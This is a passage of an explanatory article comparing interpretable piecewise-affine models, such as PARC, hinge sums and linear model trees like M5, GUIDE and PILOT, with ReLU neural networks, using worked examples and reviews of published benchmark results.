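# Can interpretable piecewise-affine models compete with neural networks?

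## What piecewise-affine models are and what they are asked to match

A piecewise-affine model is a function that divides its possible inputs into regions and applies one affine formula in each. An affine formula multiplies every input by a fixed weight, adds the results and then adds a constant. A model of house prices, for instance, might use one formula for city flats and another for farmhouses, each a weighted sum of floor area, age and distance to a station. Researchers have worked with such functions since at least the 1970s. They are appealing now because a person can check a weighted sum by hand, while nobody can do this with the millions of interacting weights in a large neural network. Proponents therefore propose piecewise-affine models as readable substitutes for neural networks, and the dispute is over how much performance is lost in the substitution.

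### Regions and formulas

An affine function of the inputs x₁, …, x_d has the form a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b, where the a's are its coefficients and b is its constant. Many papers call such functions "linear" and the models built from them "piecewise linear", although a strictly linear function has no constant.

A piecewise-affine (PWA) model consists of a finite number of regions and one affine function for each, so that

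f(x) = a_j x + b_j when x lies in region j.

Here x is the list of inputs, a_j is the list of coefficients for region j, and a_j x is the sum of the inputs weighted by those coefficients. A model with several outputs needs a matrix in place of a_j, with one row for each output. Tao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Piecewise Linear Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, require the regions to have flat boundaries, cover the whole input space, and overlap only along their boundaries. Such a division is called a partition.

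One of their examples has three inputs and two regions. The function equals x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + 1 where that sum is zero or more, and the negative of that sum everywhere else. Writing a separate formula for each region takes eight numbers. The same function can be written as the absolute value of x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + 1, which takes only four.

Neighbouring pieces in the formula above need not meet. A linear model tree, a decision tree with an affine function in each leaf, usually has jumps at the boundaries between leaves.

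Tao and colleagues restate the standard result that PWA functions are flexible enough to approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain to within any tolerance, however small, at every point. The result does not limit how many regions the PWA function may need.

### Neural networks as piecewise-affine functions

A unit in a neural network computes an affine function z of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for "rectified linear unit") that nonlinear function is max(0, z): the unit outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The graph of max(0, z) has one kink and two straight pieces. Adding such functions together, or feeding one into another, produces more kinks but never a curve. Take a network with one input and two units:

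f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1).

| Input | Unit max(0, x) | Unit max(0, x − 1) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | off | off | 0 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | on | off | x |
| x > 1 | on | on | 2x − 1 |

Two units have four combinations of on and off, but no x is both below 0 and above 1, so three regions remain. Three formulas and two breakpoints could replace this network without changing any output.

The same method works with more inputs. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) gives an example of a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden units. One hidden unit applies ReLU to 4/3 x₁ − x₂, and the other applies it to x₁ − x₂ + 1/2. The output adds the two results and a further 1/2, then clips the total to lie between 0 and 1. At the input (1/8, 1/2), the first sum is −1/3, so that unit is off, and the second is 1/8, so that unit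 is on. The output is then x₁ − x₂ + 1, which equals 5/8. The same formula holds for every input in the region where 4/3 x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≤ x₁ + 1/2, because these inequalities keep the first unit off and the second on.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes whole networks in this way. Each pattern of on and off units corresponds to a polytope, a convex cell with flat sides, in which the network is a single affine map. Units in later layers add boundaries that bend where they cross boundaries from earlier layers. *AffineLens* (2026) and *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) instead define a region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network is affine. The two definitions can give different counts. If the next layer gives a unit's output a weight of zero, switching that unit on creates a new pattern but not a new region.

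An explicit PWA model lists its regions and the affine function for each, and a readable one keeps that list short enough for a person to inspect. A trained ReLU network is also piecewise affine, but its pieces are only implicit in its weights, and it can have a very large number of them. For example, the post *On polytopes* describes a single layer that applies ReLU separately to each of d inputs. This layer has 2^d regions, one for each combination of input signs, so 30 inputs and 30 units give more than a billion.

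### Choosing a piece and applying it

A PWA model uses a rule called the gate to choose which piece to apply to each input. Hard gating applies exactly one affine function, while soft gating averages the outputs of several, with weights that depend on the input, so the model is no longer strictly piecewise affine. Networks with smooth units, such as the GELU units common in language models, are similar. Lee Sharkey, co-lead author of the polytope paper, explained to readers that such a network applies a blend of the whole set of affine maps at a given input.

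An explicit model uses separate parameters to choose which affine function to use and to apply it. One design stores a point, called a prototype, for each region and assigns each input to the region with the nearest prototype. It stores the affine functions separately, so changing one doesn't move any boundary. In a ReLU network, the same weights determine both the regions and the affine functions, so changing a function also moves the boundary of its region.

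A reader of the online version that Black and colleagues posted on 23 September 2022 asked in the comments whether these two jobs could be decoupled, and whether some other scheme could choose among a large set of linear transformations. Sharkey replied that other schemes seemed possible but that it was hard to find one "competitive with neural nets". Earlier researchers had modelled dynamical systems with N linear regions centred on N points, where the point nearest to the current state determines which dynamics apply. The same design would work for an ordinary input-output model, but it would require storing N matrices and looking up the right one each time, which becomes a burden when N is large.

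Zach Furman, another commenter, answered from the theory of splines, which are functions stitched together from simple pieces. Spline researchers had tried fitting both the partition and the pieces freely, and found the problem computationally intractable. Much of the field therefore fixed the partition, for instance to a uniform grid, and fitted only the pieces. But a uniform grid has the same resolution where the function is simple as where it is intricate. Furman thinks neural networks are good approximators because of the coupling, which lets training move the boundaries to where detail is needed while keeping the computation tractable. Furman compared this to the 3D models of video-game characters, which have most of their polygons in the face.

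One reply was about storage and the other about fitting, and neither commenter offered a measurement. The reader had also noticed that neighbouring regions of a network cannot have arbitrary maps, because crossing a boundary switches one unit and so changes only one row of one weight matrix. Each piece of an explicit model can have any coefficients, but it also needs its own storage and its own training examples. An affine function of d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so fewer than d + 1 examples are not enough to determine a region's formula without some outside constraint. In a network, an example from one region adjusts weights that many other regions share.

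Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) had already provided some evidence on decoupling in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*. A ReLU unit multiplies a weighted sum by a gate of 0 or 1, using the same weights w for both. They gave the gate separate weights u, so that the unit outputs w·x when u·x is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot adjust u because a tiny change in u almost never flips the gate, so the gradient is zero. They therefore drew the gates at random and kept them fixed. With one hidden layer, fitting the remaining weights to minimize squared error is then ordinary linear regression.

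That simplicity let them prove a stronger memorization bound than the best they knew of for ReLU networks. They showed that on the order of m/d decoupled units, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to memorize m random examples with d inputs each, while the ReLU bound required m²/d. In experiments, both kinds of network needed roughly m/d units. ReLU networks did slightly better on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). When the networks had too few units to memorize every example, 2k decoupled units matched k ReLU units.

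A factor of two is a mild penalty for using untrained gates, but it comes from one artificial task and networks with a single hidden layer, and Fiat and colleagues do not recommend their units for practical use. Their model is also not an explicit list of pieces. Each of its k gates switches separately, so the sum can have as many regions as a ReLU network of the same width. The storage problem that Sharkey described and the readability of a model both come from writing the pieces out one by one, not from decoupling alone.

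### When a person can read the model

A model is interpretable by design when the computation that makes its predictions is also their explanation. The alternative is to build an opaque model and then approximate its behaviour with something simpler, but the approximation can be inaccurate.

To meet this standard, a PWA model must satisfy four conditions. The coefficients shown must be the ones that produce the output. There must be few enough pieces for someone to go through them. The inputs must be meaningful in themselves, as blood pressure is to a doctor and the brightness of pixel 4,017 is not. The gate must also be readable, so that someone can see why one formula applied rather than its neighbour. A ReLU network meets the first condition, because the pattern of active units gives the exact formula for any input. But it has too many pieces, and its gate is a long set of inequalities,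 up to one for every hidden unit.

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) finds two different reasons why researchers consider linear models and small decision trees readable. A linear model is readable because of the form of its function. Each coefficient gives the strength of one input, the contributions add up without interacting, and a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. A tree with a constant in each leaf is readable because of the form of its partition, in which a short sequence of yes-or-no splits describes each region. The behaviour in one leaf does not indicate the behaviour in the next, so a reader has to start with the whole tree.

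A PWA model calls for both kinds of reading, because its coefficients apply only within one region. Räz finds the same mixture in multivariate adaptive regression splines, a method that builds its formula from hinges such as max(0, x − t) and chooses the formula's size using a score that penalizes both extra variables and extra splits. No theory determines how to weigh variables against splits. The designer of a PWA model faces the same choice, for example between a dozen regions with two inputs in each formula and two regions with a dozen inputs in each.

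Räz treats readability as a matter of degree. A model becomes less readable as it grows and takes more inputs, and a tree allowed to grow without limit can fit any finite dataset, but by then it is no longer readable. He sets no threshold, but these rough examples show the effect of size. In a formula with 300 inputs, a reader can understand each term but not the whole, unless most of the coefficients are zero. A linear model tree with 300 leaves and 20 inputs has 6,300 coefficients, too many to keep in mind. A single prediction from that tree may still be easy to follow. If the tree is balanced, at most nine yes-or-no questions lead to the leaf, where a formula with 21 coefficients gives the prediction.

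A different problem is that correlated inputs can make a model's formula misleading. Suppose a model of house prices uses x₁ and x₂, two measurements of the same floor area that nearly always agree. Then 3x₁, 3x₂ and 10x₁ − 7x₂ give almost identical predictions, and training may produce any of them. Someone who reads the last formula will conclude that x₂ lowers the price. The formula is exactly what the model computes, but it is a poor guide to what affects house prices. Räz distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world, and interpretability by design ensures only the first. Dividing the data into regions can make this problem worse, because inputs that vary independently across the whole dataset may be correlated within a small region.

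### What counts as competing

The first criterion is accuracy on unseen data, meaning examples from the same source that were not used to build the model. A tree can reproduce its training examples perfectly just by being large, so a perfect fit to them is not evidence that it will be accurate on new ones.

Models should be compared on how many numbers they store as well as on accuracy, because an explicit model can always fit more closely with more regions. With N regions, d inputs and one output, the affine functions take N(d + 1) numbers. Prototypes add another Nd. A binary tree adds far fewer, with one input label and one threshold for each of its N − 1 splits. For a network, the count is the number of weights and constants. If an explicit model needs a thousand times a network's storage to equal its accuracy, the match matters little on a small device, and the model is probably no longer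 readable.

Prediction time depends on more than how much a model stores. A balanced tree with a million leaves reaches the right leaf in about twenty comparisons and then evaluates one formula, whereas a standard network uses all its weights for every input. A plain search for the nearest of N prototypes computes N distances. Methods that fit a new affine function for each query are slower still.

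The remaining test is what one can prove about a model, for instance that a controller's output never exceeds a safe limit. Finding the largest value of an affine function over a single region is a linear programme, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Preto and Finger also use linear programming to check whether one affine piece lies above another throughout a region. An explicit model lists its regions and pieces, so one can prove a limit by solving one small linear programme for each region. A ReLU network has the same kind of pieces but doesn't come with a list of them, so a proof about it has to start without one.

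## Regions set by prototypes or by linear boundaries

A gate that picks the nearest prototype is the easiest to read. If one prototype is a typical city flat and another a typical farmhouse, a reader can see that a house got the city formula because its measurements are closer to the flat's.

### From distances to flat boundaries

Distance involves squares, yet the boundary between two nearest-prototype regions is always flat. Take prototypes p and q, and write ‖v‖² for the sum of the squared entries of v. An input x is at least as close to p as to q when

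‖x − p‖² ≤ ‖x − q‖².

Expanding both sides gives

‖x‖² − 2p·x + ‖p‖² ≤ ‖x‖² − 2q·x + ‖q‖²,

and ‖x‖² cancels, which leaves

2(q − p)·x ≤ ‖q‖² − ‖p‖².

This is a linear inequality in x. For p = (0, 0) and q = (4, 2), it becomes 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5. Its boundary is the line that crosses the segment from p to q at a right angle at the midpoint, (2, 1). With K prototypes, K − 1 such inequalities define each region, so each region is convex and has flat sides. This division of the space is called a Voronoi diagram.

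This gate depends on the units of the inputs. If a dataset gives floor area in square centimetres and age in years, differences in area dominate the distances, and the regions divide houses by area alone. Modellers therefore rescale the inputs before they compute distances.

The same algebra leads to a more general gate. The nearest prototype is the one with the largest score p_j·x − ½‖p_j‖², an affine function of x whose constant is determined by its coefficients. Giving each region j a score w_j·x + c_j with its own constant allows more arrangements of regions, and the boundaries stay flat because two affine scores are equal along a flat surface. For example, prototypes can't produce a one-input model with breakpoints at 0, 1, 10 and 11. The second prototype would have to lie between 0 and 1. Each breakpoint is halfway between neighbouring prototypes, so the third would lie between 1 and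 2 and the fourth between 18 and 19, outside its own region from 10 to 11. The five scores 0, x, 2x − 1, 3x − 11 and 4x − 22 give exactly these breakpoints. The drawback is that w_j and c_j don't describe a typical house in the region, as a prototype does.

Under both gates every region is convex. An L-shaped area needs at least two regions, even if one formula would fit all of it.

Some neural networks are also called prototype models, but they work differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes a design in which a network converts the input into internal features, compares these features with stored prototypes, and combines the similarities using linear weights. The boundaries of such a model are generally not flat in the original inputs, and its explanation relies on a learned measure of similarity.

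### How PARC finds regions and formulas together

Fitting a piecewise-affine model means learning both the regions and their formulas from the data. If we knew the regions, we could fit a linear regression in each, and if we knew the formulas, we could assign each training point to the one that predicts it best.

Many earlier methods first grouped the points, with a formula for each group, and only then looked for flat boundaries between the groups. Bemporad (2021), in *Piecewise linear regression and classification*, combines these jobs in an algorithm called PARC (Piecewise Affine Regression and Classification). The user chooses the number of pieces, K. A standard clustering method, K-means++, makes a first grouping of the training points by their inputs alone. PARC then repeats three steps:

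1. Fit a formula in each cluster. For a numerical target this is a ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. For a target with categories it is a softmax regression, which gives each category an affine score and converts the scores into probabilities.
2. Refit the boundaries. One option moves each prototype to the average of the points in its cluster. The other runs a softmax regression that predicts a point's cluster from its inputs, which yields the K affine scores of the general gate.
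3. Reassign each training point to the cluster with the lowest value of prediction error + σ × separation cost. The separation cost is the squared distance to the cluster's prototype. With the general gate, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the boundary model gives to that cluster.

PARC stops when no point changes cluster.

The weight σ sets the trade-off between reducing prediction error and keeping the clusters separable by flat boundaries. For example, a point on the far left of the data may lie exactly on the formula for the far right. Moving it to that cluster removes its prediction error, but then no flat boundary separates the clusters. At σ = 0, only prediction error counts. When σ is very large, PARC amounts to dividing up the inputs first and then running a regression in each part.

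All three steps minimize the same total, which is the prediction errors and penalties plus σ times the separation costs. Steps 1 and 2 find the best formulas and boundaries for the current assignment of points, and step 3 then finds the best assignment for those formulas and boundaries. Each step could leave everything as it was, so none can raise the total. There are finitely many ways to put N points into K clusters, and PARC breaks ties by a fixed rule, so it cannot cycle and must eventually stop.

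Bemporad's proof has a small gap here. The ridge penalty on a formula grows with the number of points in its cluster, so moving a point changes the penalties, but the rule in step 3 does not include this change. Adding α/N times the sum of the formula's squared coefficients to the cost in step 3, where α is the penalty weight, makes the argument exact. In the experiments on real data, α was 0.1 and N was at least 400, so this term is usually negligible.

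PARC finds only a local minimum. Changing the final formulas alone or the final assignment alone can't lower the total, but changing both together might. PARC never raises the total from one step to the next, so it can't reach a better solution if the total would have to rise along the way. The initial clusters therefore affect the quality of the final model.

### Jumps at the boundaries

When PARC stops, some training points may still lie on the wrong side of their cluster's boundary. The user can then assign every point to a region using the final boundaries and fit the formulas one last time. This procedure does not force neighbouring formulas to agree where their regions meet. Two different formulas agree, if at all, along a flat surface, and the model is continuous only if this surface coincides with the boundary.

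Suppose the data follow the curve y = x², spread evenly from x = 0 to x = 3, and the boundary is at x = 1. Least squares gives the formula x − 1/6 on the left and 4x − 11/3 on the right. As x increases past the boundary, the prediction drops from 5/6 to 1/3, even though the curve is rising there.

Because of such jumps, two nearly identical houses can get noticeably different prices, and a controller's command can change abruptly. Jumps are useful, though, when the process itself has them, as when a tax rises at a threshold. A continuous model can only approximate such a jump with a steep slope.

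### PARC's results

Bemporad measures the fit of numerical predictions with R², which is 1 minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does worse than always predicting the average scores below 0.

One test used 1,000 random points from the function

y = sin(4x₁ − 5(x₂ − ½)²) + 2x₂,

800 of them for training and 200 for testing. These are the average R² scores on the test points:

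| Version of PARC | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 8 | K = 12 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General gate, σ = 1 | 0.548 | 0.883 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Prototypes, σ = 1 | 0.548 | 0.868 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| General gate, σ = 10,000 | 0.548 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.998 |

Five pieces capture nearly all of the variation. The last row approximates the older approach of choosing regions first and formulas afterwards. Choosing them together helps most when there are few pieces, which is also when a person can read the model. With three pieces it raises the score from 0.816 to 0.883, and with 30 it makes almost no difference. Prototypes lower the score only slightly, by at most 0.015. But this is an easy setting, because with two inputs each formula has only three unknowns, and even 30 pieces leave about 27 training points for each.

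In a harder test, Bemporad compared PARC with a single ridge regression, a decision tree with ten splits, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer of K units. The test used 26 regression datasets from a public benchmark collection, each with 500 to 5,000 examples. Bemporad chose K between 2 and 15 by cross-validation, which scores each candidate on parts of the training data not used to fit it.

On unseen data, PARC beat the tree on 20 of the 26 datasets. It also beat the single regression on 20. However, 18 of the 26 are artificial datasets generated from a formula by the statistician Jerome Friedman. PARC beat the single regression on all 18 of these but on only two of the other eight, so on the other six, one affine function did at least as well as several.

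Bemporad concludes that PARC and the networks gave the best results on unseen data. The published numbers cannot support this conclusion for the networks, because the training and test tables list the same network scores. All 26 averages and their standard deviations match to three decimals. These are probably training scores, since on the larger datasets they vary as little between runs as the other methods' training scores do. If so, the test table overstates the networks' performance on unseen data.

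Two air-pollution datasets with 400 training examples and 29 inputs show the risk of using too many pieces. With 12 pieces, R² on the training data reached 0.768 for one and 0.855 for the other. On unseen data it was −0.896 and −0.189, so predicting the average would have been better. The 12 formulas had 30 unknowns each, or 360 in total, almost as many as the training examples.

Bemporad compared PARC with a neural network on 21 classification datasets, giving the network five units and PARC up to five pieces. On the training data, PARC with five pieces had the best accuracy on about three quarters of the datasets. On unseen data, the network was more accurate than five-piece PARC on 12 datasets and less accurate on four, and the two tied to two decimal places on the other five. Most differences were a few percentage points, but on one simulated genetics dataset the network scored 65% and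 PARC 54%.

These networks were tiny. Bemporad matched units to pieces because an optimization solver needs one yes-or-no variable for each unit or piece, and PARC is mainly meant to produce models that a solver can handle. In *A Piecewise Linear Regression and Classification Algorithm*, Bemporad (2023) later used PARC to learn models of systems with both continuous and discrete behaviour for use in control. Matching units to pieces does not give the two models the same number of regions, since five ReLU units can create up to 32. It also does not show how PARC would do against a network of ordinary size. Bemporad accepts that deep networks, larger trees and random forests (averages of many trees) may predict better and train faster. Even the small network sometimes trained much faster than PARC. On a dataset of white wines, it took 3 seconds, while PARC with five pieces took 105.

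### Hinges

Breiman (1993) had already proposed a continuous model in *Hinging Hyperplanes for Regression, Classification, and Function Approximation*. The model is a sum of hinge functions, each of which is the larger or the smaller of two affine functions. The graph of a hinge function is two flat sheets that meet along a fold.

To find a hinge, Breiman starts with an arbitrary split of the data and fits an affine function on each side by least squares. The place where these two functions are equal becomes the next split, and the procedure repeats. In the example of y = x² from 0 to 3, the split at 1 gave x − 1/6 and 4x − 11/3. These are equal at x = 7/6, so the split moves there. Further rounds bring it to 1.5, where both formulas predict 1.875 and the jump is gone. The formulas determine the boundary in this method, while PARC keeps the two separate.

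In 400 simulated trials without noise, with 250 points and 6 or 12 inputs, the search found the correct hinge every time. But it failed in 13 of 100 trials with 12 inputs when only 20 points lay on one side of the hinge, where an affine function has 13 unknowns. *Approximation by hinge functions* also gives constructed examples on which the search diverges.

Breiman fits a whole function by adding hinges one at a time, fitting each to the remaining error and then readjusting the earlier ones. He proved that, for sufficiently smooth functions, some sum of K hinges has a squared error of at most a constant divided by K. This bound can be very loose. For a bell-shaped function of four inputs, the bound is about 20,700/K, while the measured error was close to 0.022/K.

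Breiman offered hinges as an alternative to neural networks and reported fitting times several orders of magnitude shorter. That comparison was with the networks and training methods of the early 1990s, when units were usually smooth S-shaped functions. A modern reader will notice how close the two models are, because

max(u, v) = v + max(0, u − v).

Each hinge is therefore an affine function plus a ReLU unit, and a sum of hinges is an affine function plus a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Like that network, the sum can have far too many regions for a person to read.

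With two or more inputs, sums of hinges also cannot represent every continuous PWA function exactly, as *Efficient hinging hyperplanes neural network and its application in nonlinear system identification* (2019) points out. Taking the maximum of more than two affine functions at a time solves this. *Representing Piecewise Linear Functions by Functions with Small Arity* (Koutschan, Moser and colleagues, 2023) shows that with n inputs, maxima of n + 1 affine functions are always enough, and that max(0, x₁, …, x_n) cannot be built from maxima of fewer. So with two inputs, sums of hinges can approximate max(0, x₁, x₂) but cannot represent it exactly.

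### Maxima of minima

Another continuous form uses maxima and minima instead of a sum. *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions* (Ovchinnikov, 2018) proves that any continuous PWA function on a closed convex domain is a maximum of minima of its affine pieces. For example, the function that clips x to between 0 and 1 is max(0, min(x, 1)). Comparing the pieces determines which one applies, so no separate gate is needed.

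To build the formula, the proof first cuts the domain along every surface where two of the pieces are equal, so that within each cell the pieces keep a fixed order from lowest to highest. For each cell, it then takes the minimum of all the pieces that are at or above the function there. This minimum equals the function in its own cell, and Ovchinnikov shows that it never exceeds the function in any other cell. The maximum of all these minima therefore equals the function.

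The form contains only the original formulas, but it doesn't show where each one applies. The reader has to work that out from the comparisons, which can be as hard to follow as a list of boundaries when there are many pieces.

### Recent work

A third way to write a continuous PWA function is as the maximum of one group of affine functions minus the maximum of another. Kanj and Lee (2026), in *Locally Near Optimal Piecewise Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, fit this form by gradient descent. At each step they adjust an affine function using only the training points where it is currently the largest in its group. With k functions in each group, the region where any function in the first group is largest can overlap the region for any function in the second, so 2k stored functions can give about k² pieces (eight functions can give 16). After training, one can delete a function that is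 never the largest on its own, such as x/2 in max(−x, x, x/2), without changing any prediction.

Kanj and Lee prove that the number of examples their method needs grows linearly with the number of inputs, up to a logarithmic factor, and that no method can improve on this. The guarantee assumes that the data come from such a function and that the search starts close to the right answer. They look for a good starting point by trying many random candidates, and an exhaustive version of this step takes time exponential in k.

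They also tested the method on small real datasets, with at most 1,000 examples and fewer than 100 inputs. It did about as well as a slower method that fits a difference of two convex functions, and better than nearest neighbours, multivariate adaptive regression splines and ReLU networks. Each group had at most four affine functions. The networks had at most four layers of four units, so, as with PARC, beating them is little evidence of how the method compares with networks of the size people normally train.

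Other recent papers compare PWA models with different methods. *Parameter Estimation and Inference in a Continuous Piecewise Linear Regression Model* (2025) develops a faster way to estimate the coefficients of a continuous model with k pieces, and compares it with a general-purpose search method. *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models* (2026) is closer to the prototype idea, because it learns a linear model around each of several points of interest. In one experiment on synthetic data, where the user supplied these points in advance, its test R² was 0.998. Support vector regression (a standard statistical learning method) scored 0.972 in its flexible form and 0.596 in its linear form. However, the data suited the method, and finding the points of interest when they aren't supplied poses the same clustering problem as in PARC.

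Local linear models have come closer to strong modern predictors in *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026), which reports results on 17 datasets. However, these models weight the training data by similarity to each query and do not store a fixed list of regions.

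## Decision trees with a linear model in each leaf

In a linear model tree, the gate is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the floor area is above 90 square metres and whether the house is older than 50 years. Most trees use one input per question, so a reader can follow the gate without computing distances, and changing an input's units only rescales its thresholds.

### One split by hand

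Most algorithms grow a tree from the top. They start with all the training points in one group, try the possible thresholds on each input, and keep the split that reduces the error most. They then split each of the two resulting groups the same way, and stop when a group is too small or no split helps enough. Some algorithms prune the tree afterwards by replacing a branch with a single leaf where the branch doesn't reduce the error enough to justify its size.

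Suppose a crop yields 1, 2, 4, 4, 2 and 1 tonnes at fertilizer doses of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The best single line through these points is flat, at 7/3 tonnes, and its squared errors add up to 9.33. A line has two unknowns, so we require at least two points on each side, which leaves three possible splits:

| Split | Squared error with a line on each side | Squared error with a constant on each side |
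|---|---|---|
| None | 9.33 | 9.33 |
| Between doses 2 and 3 | 0.70 | 7.25 |
| Between doses 3 and 4 | 0.33 | 9.33 |
| Between doses 4 and 5 | 0.70 | 7.25 |

When each leaf has a linear model, the best split is the middle one, at 3.5. The formula is 1.5x − 2/3 below this threshold and 59/6 − 1.5x above it. The predicted yield rises by 1.5 tonnes per unit of fertilizer up to the threshold and then falls at the same rate.

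If each leaf predicts a constant, the middle split is the worst of the three. Both halves have the same average as the full data, 7/3 tonnes, so the split does not reduce the error.

The other two splits each leave one line with only two points. Such a line always has zero error, however noisy the data, so algorithms set a minimum group size or penalize extra parameters.

### M5, GUIDE and PILOT

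The most widely used linear model tree is M5. Quinlan (1992) introduced it in *Learning with Continuous Classes* as an improvement on CART, the standard algorithm for trees with constant leaves. M5 chooses the split that most reduces the standard deviation of the target within the groups, and it fits formulas only after the tree has grown, so it would never start with the middle split in the crop example. Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2023) also object, in *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT*, that M5 builds its tree without regard to the linear models that will go into the leaves.

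M5 limits the size of the tree by pruning it from the bottom up. At each node it fits a linear formula, drops the inputs that contribute little, and keeps either this formula or the branch below, whichever has the lower estimated error. Training error makes large models look more accurate than they are, so M5 multiplies the average error by (n + ν)/(n − ν), where n is the number of training cases and ν is the number of parameters. With 20 cases, this factor is about 1.2 for a formula with two parameters and 3 for one with ten.

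M5 also smooths its predictions by averaging the leaf's formula with the formulas at the nodes above it, so the leaf's formula alone no longer gives the exact output. Because the averaging weights are the same for every input that reaches a given leaf, the average is also an affine function, and software can show that function instead.

Quinlan tested M5 on noisy artificial data that follow one formula when x₁ is 1 and another when x₁ is −1. From 200 examples, CART had grown a tree with 13 leaves, while M5 grew one with two. M5's squared error was 9.5% of the target's variance, compared with 17% for CART. On 563 peptides with 128 inputs, M5's trees averaged 9.6 leaves and had an error of 21.4%, compared with 38.5% for a single linear regression. Building a tree for the peptides took less than a minute on a workstation of the time.

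A search over every input and threshold is biased toward inputs with many distinct values. An input with a hundred distinct values offers 99 thresholds and a yes-or-no input only one, so the first has more chances to look useful by luck. *Regression Trees with Unbiased Variable Selection and Interaction Detection* (Loh, 2002) presents GUIDE, an algorithm designed to remove this bias. GUIDE fits one formula to the whole group and records which points lie above it and which below. In the crop example, the two middle points lie above the flat line and the four outer points below it. A chi-square test then measures how strongly a point's position above or below the fit depends on each input. GUIDE picks the input with the strongest dependence and only then looks for a threshold, which also avoids fitting formulas for every possible split. Like CART, it grows a large tree and then prunes it.

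PILOT, the algorithm of Raymaekers and colleagues, doesn't prune. At each node it compares five models of a single input: a constant, a line, two constants, two lines that meet, and two lines that need not meet. It passes the remaining errors down to the next node, and a leaf's formula is the sum of the pieces along its path. To choose among the models, PILOT minimizes the Bayesian information criterion,

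n log(RSS/n) + ν log n,

where RSS is the sum of squared errors and ν is 1, 2, 5, 5 or 7 for the five models in the order above. For the crop data, the scores are 4.4 for a constant, 6.2 for a line, about 10.1 for two constants, −4.8 for two separate lines, and −8.4 for two lines that meet at 3.5. The last two models make the same errors, because the two best lines happen to meet at 3.5, so the criterion prefers the one with the smaller penalty. (By default PILOT would not split so small a group, since it requires ten cases.) When the constant has the lowest score, PILOT stops at that node.

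Using one input at a time also makes PILOT fast. As the threshold moves past each training case, PILOT only updates a few sums, so its running time grows with the numbers of cases and inputs in the same way as CART's. Some older algorithms instead fit full regressions at every node. The running time of one, SMOTI, grows with the square of the number of cases and the cube of the number of inputs, so doubling both makes it 32 times slower.

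Raymaekers and colleagues compared six methods on 20 datasets, dividing each method's mean squared error by the lowest on that dataset. This ratio averaged 1.18 for PILOT, 1.73 for ridge regression, 2.09 for CART and 2.88 for M5. PILOT beat CART on 17 datasets and M5 on 15. But ridge regression beat PILOT on eight, even though it fits only a single affine function. It also often matched PARC on real data.

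The worst result in this comparison came from a 1979 algorithm by Jerome Friedman, probably the first linear model tree. On one dataset its error was 116 times the lowest, because a test case had an input value outside the training range and the leaf's linear model extrapolated to it. A leaf that predicts a constant can't make this kind of error. Quinlan had left open whether the ability to extrapolate is an advantage or a cause for concern. PILOT avoids such errors by moving out-of-range values to the nearest edge of the training range before it applies a formula.

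### Searching for the whole tree at once

M5, GUIDE and PILOT are all greedy, meaning they fix each split without considering the splits that will follow. A split that looks useless alone may be necessary for a good one below it, and in parity problems every first split looks useless. In *Optimal trees for prediction and prescription*, a thesis supervised by Dimitris Bertsimas, Dunn identifies greedy training as a key reason classical trees perform worse than boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, and random forests.

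Bertsimas and Dunn instead choose all the splits together by solving a mixed-integer linear programme (MILP), a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees* (Roselli and Frank, 2025) uses this approach for trees with linear leaves. Each training point has a yes-or-no variable for every leaf, recording whether the point ends up there, and each leaf's formula has to fit only its own points. The solver minimizes a constant times the sum of the absolute errors, plus the sum of the sizes of the coefficients. With 1,000 points and four leaves, assigning points to leaves alone takes 4,000 yes-or-no variables.

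The solver is slow. Roselli and Frank allowed it an hour for each problem and limited trees to four leaves. With one split, it usually finished, taking anywhere from under a second to almost half an hour. With two or three splits, it almost always ran out of time, so most of the larger "optimal" trees are only the best it found within the hour.

The optimal trees were still accurate for their size. On 20 regression datasets, they had lower error on ten, and the trees of M5P, a later version of M5, had lower error on the other ten. The optimal trees had at most four leaves, while seven of the M5P trees averaged more than ten leaves and the largest averaged about 100. The linear leaves helped, since optimal trees with constant leaves and the same size limit did worse on 17 of the 20 datasets.

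CART had the lowest error of the four kinds of tree on ten datasets, but usually with hundreds of leaves. On one dataset it grew 1,914 leaves from 1,915 points. These trees seem to be unpruned, so the comparison exaggerates how many leaves a constant-leaf tree needs. Random forests did best overall, with the lowest error on half the regression datasets.

One variation could make these trees easier to read. On data about car fuel consumption, Roselli and Frank let the tree split only on categories, such as the number of cylinders, and let the formulas use only measurements, such as weight. The tree then defines types of car and gives each type a formula. This reduced the error relative to always predicting the average from 0.39 to 0.33, but increased the number of leaves from two or three to about seven.

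Other researchers are looking for faster exact methods. *Piecewise Constant and Linear Regression Trees* uses dynamic programming. Once the top split is fixed, the two sides are separate problems, and the search can store and reuse their solutions. *RS-ORT* (2025) uses branch and bound, which discards groups of trees that cannot beat the best one found so far. Finding an optimal regression tree is NP-hard, so no known method, including these two, is fast on every large problem.

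### Splits on a weighted sum

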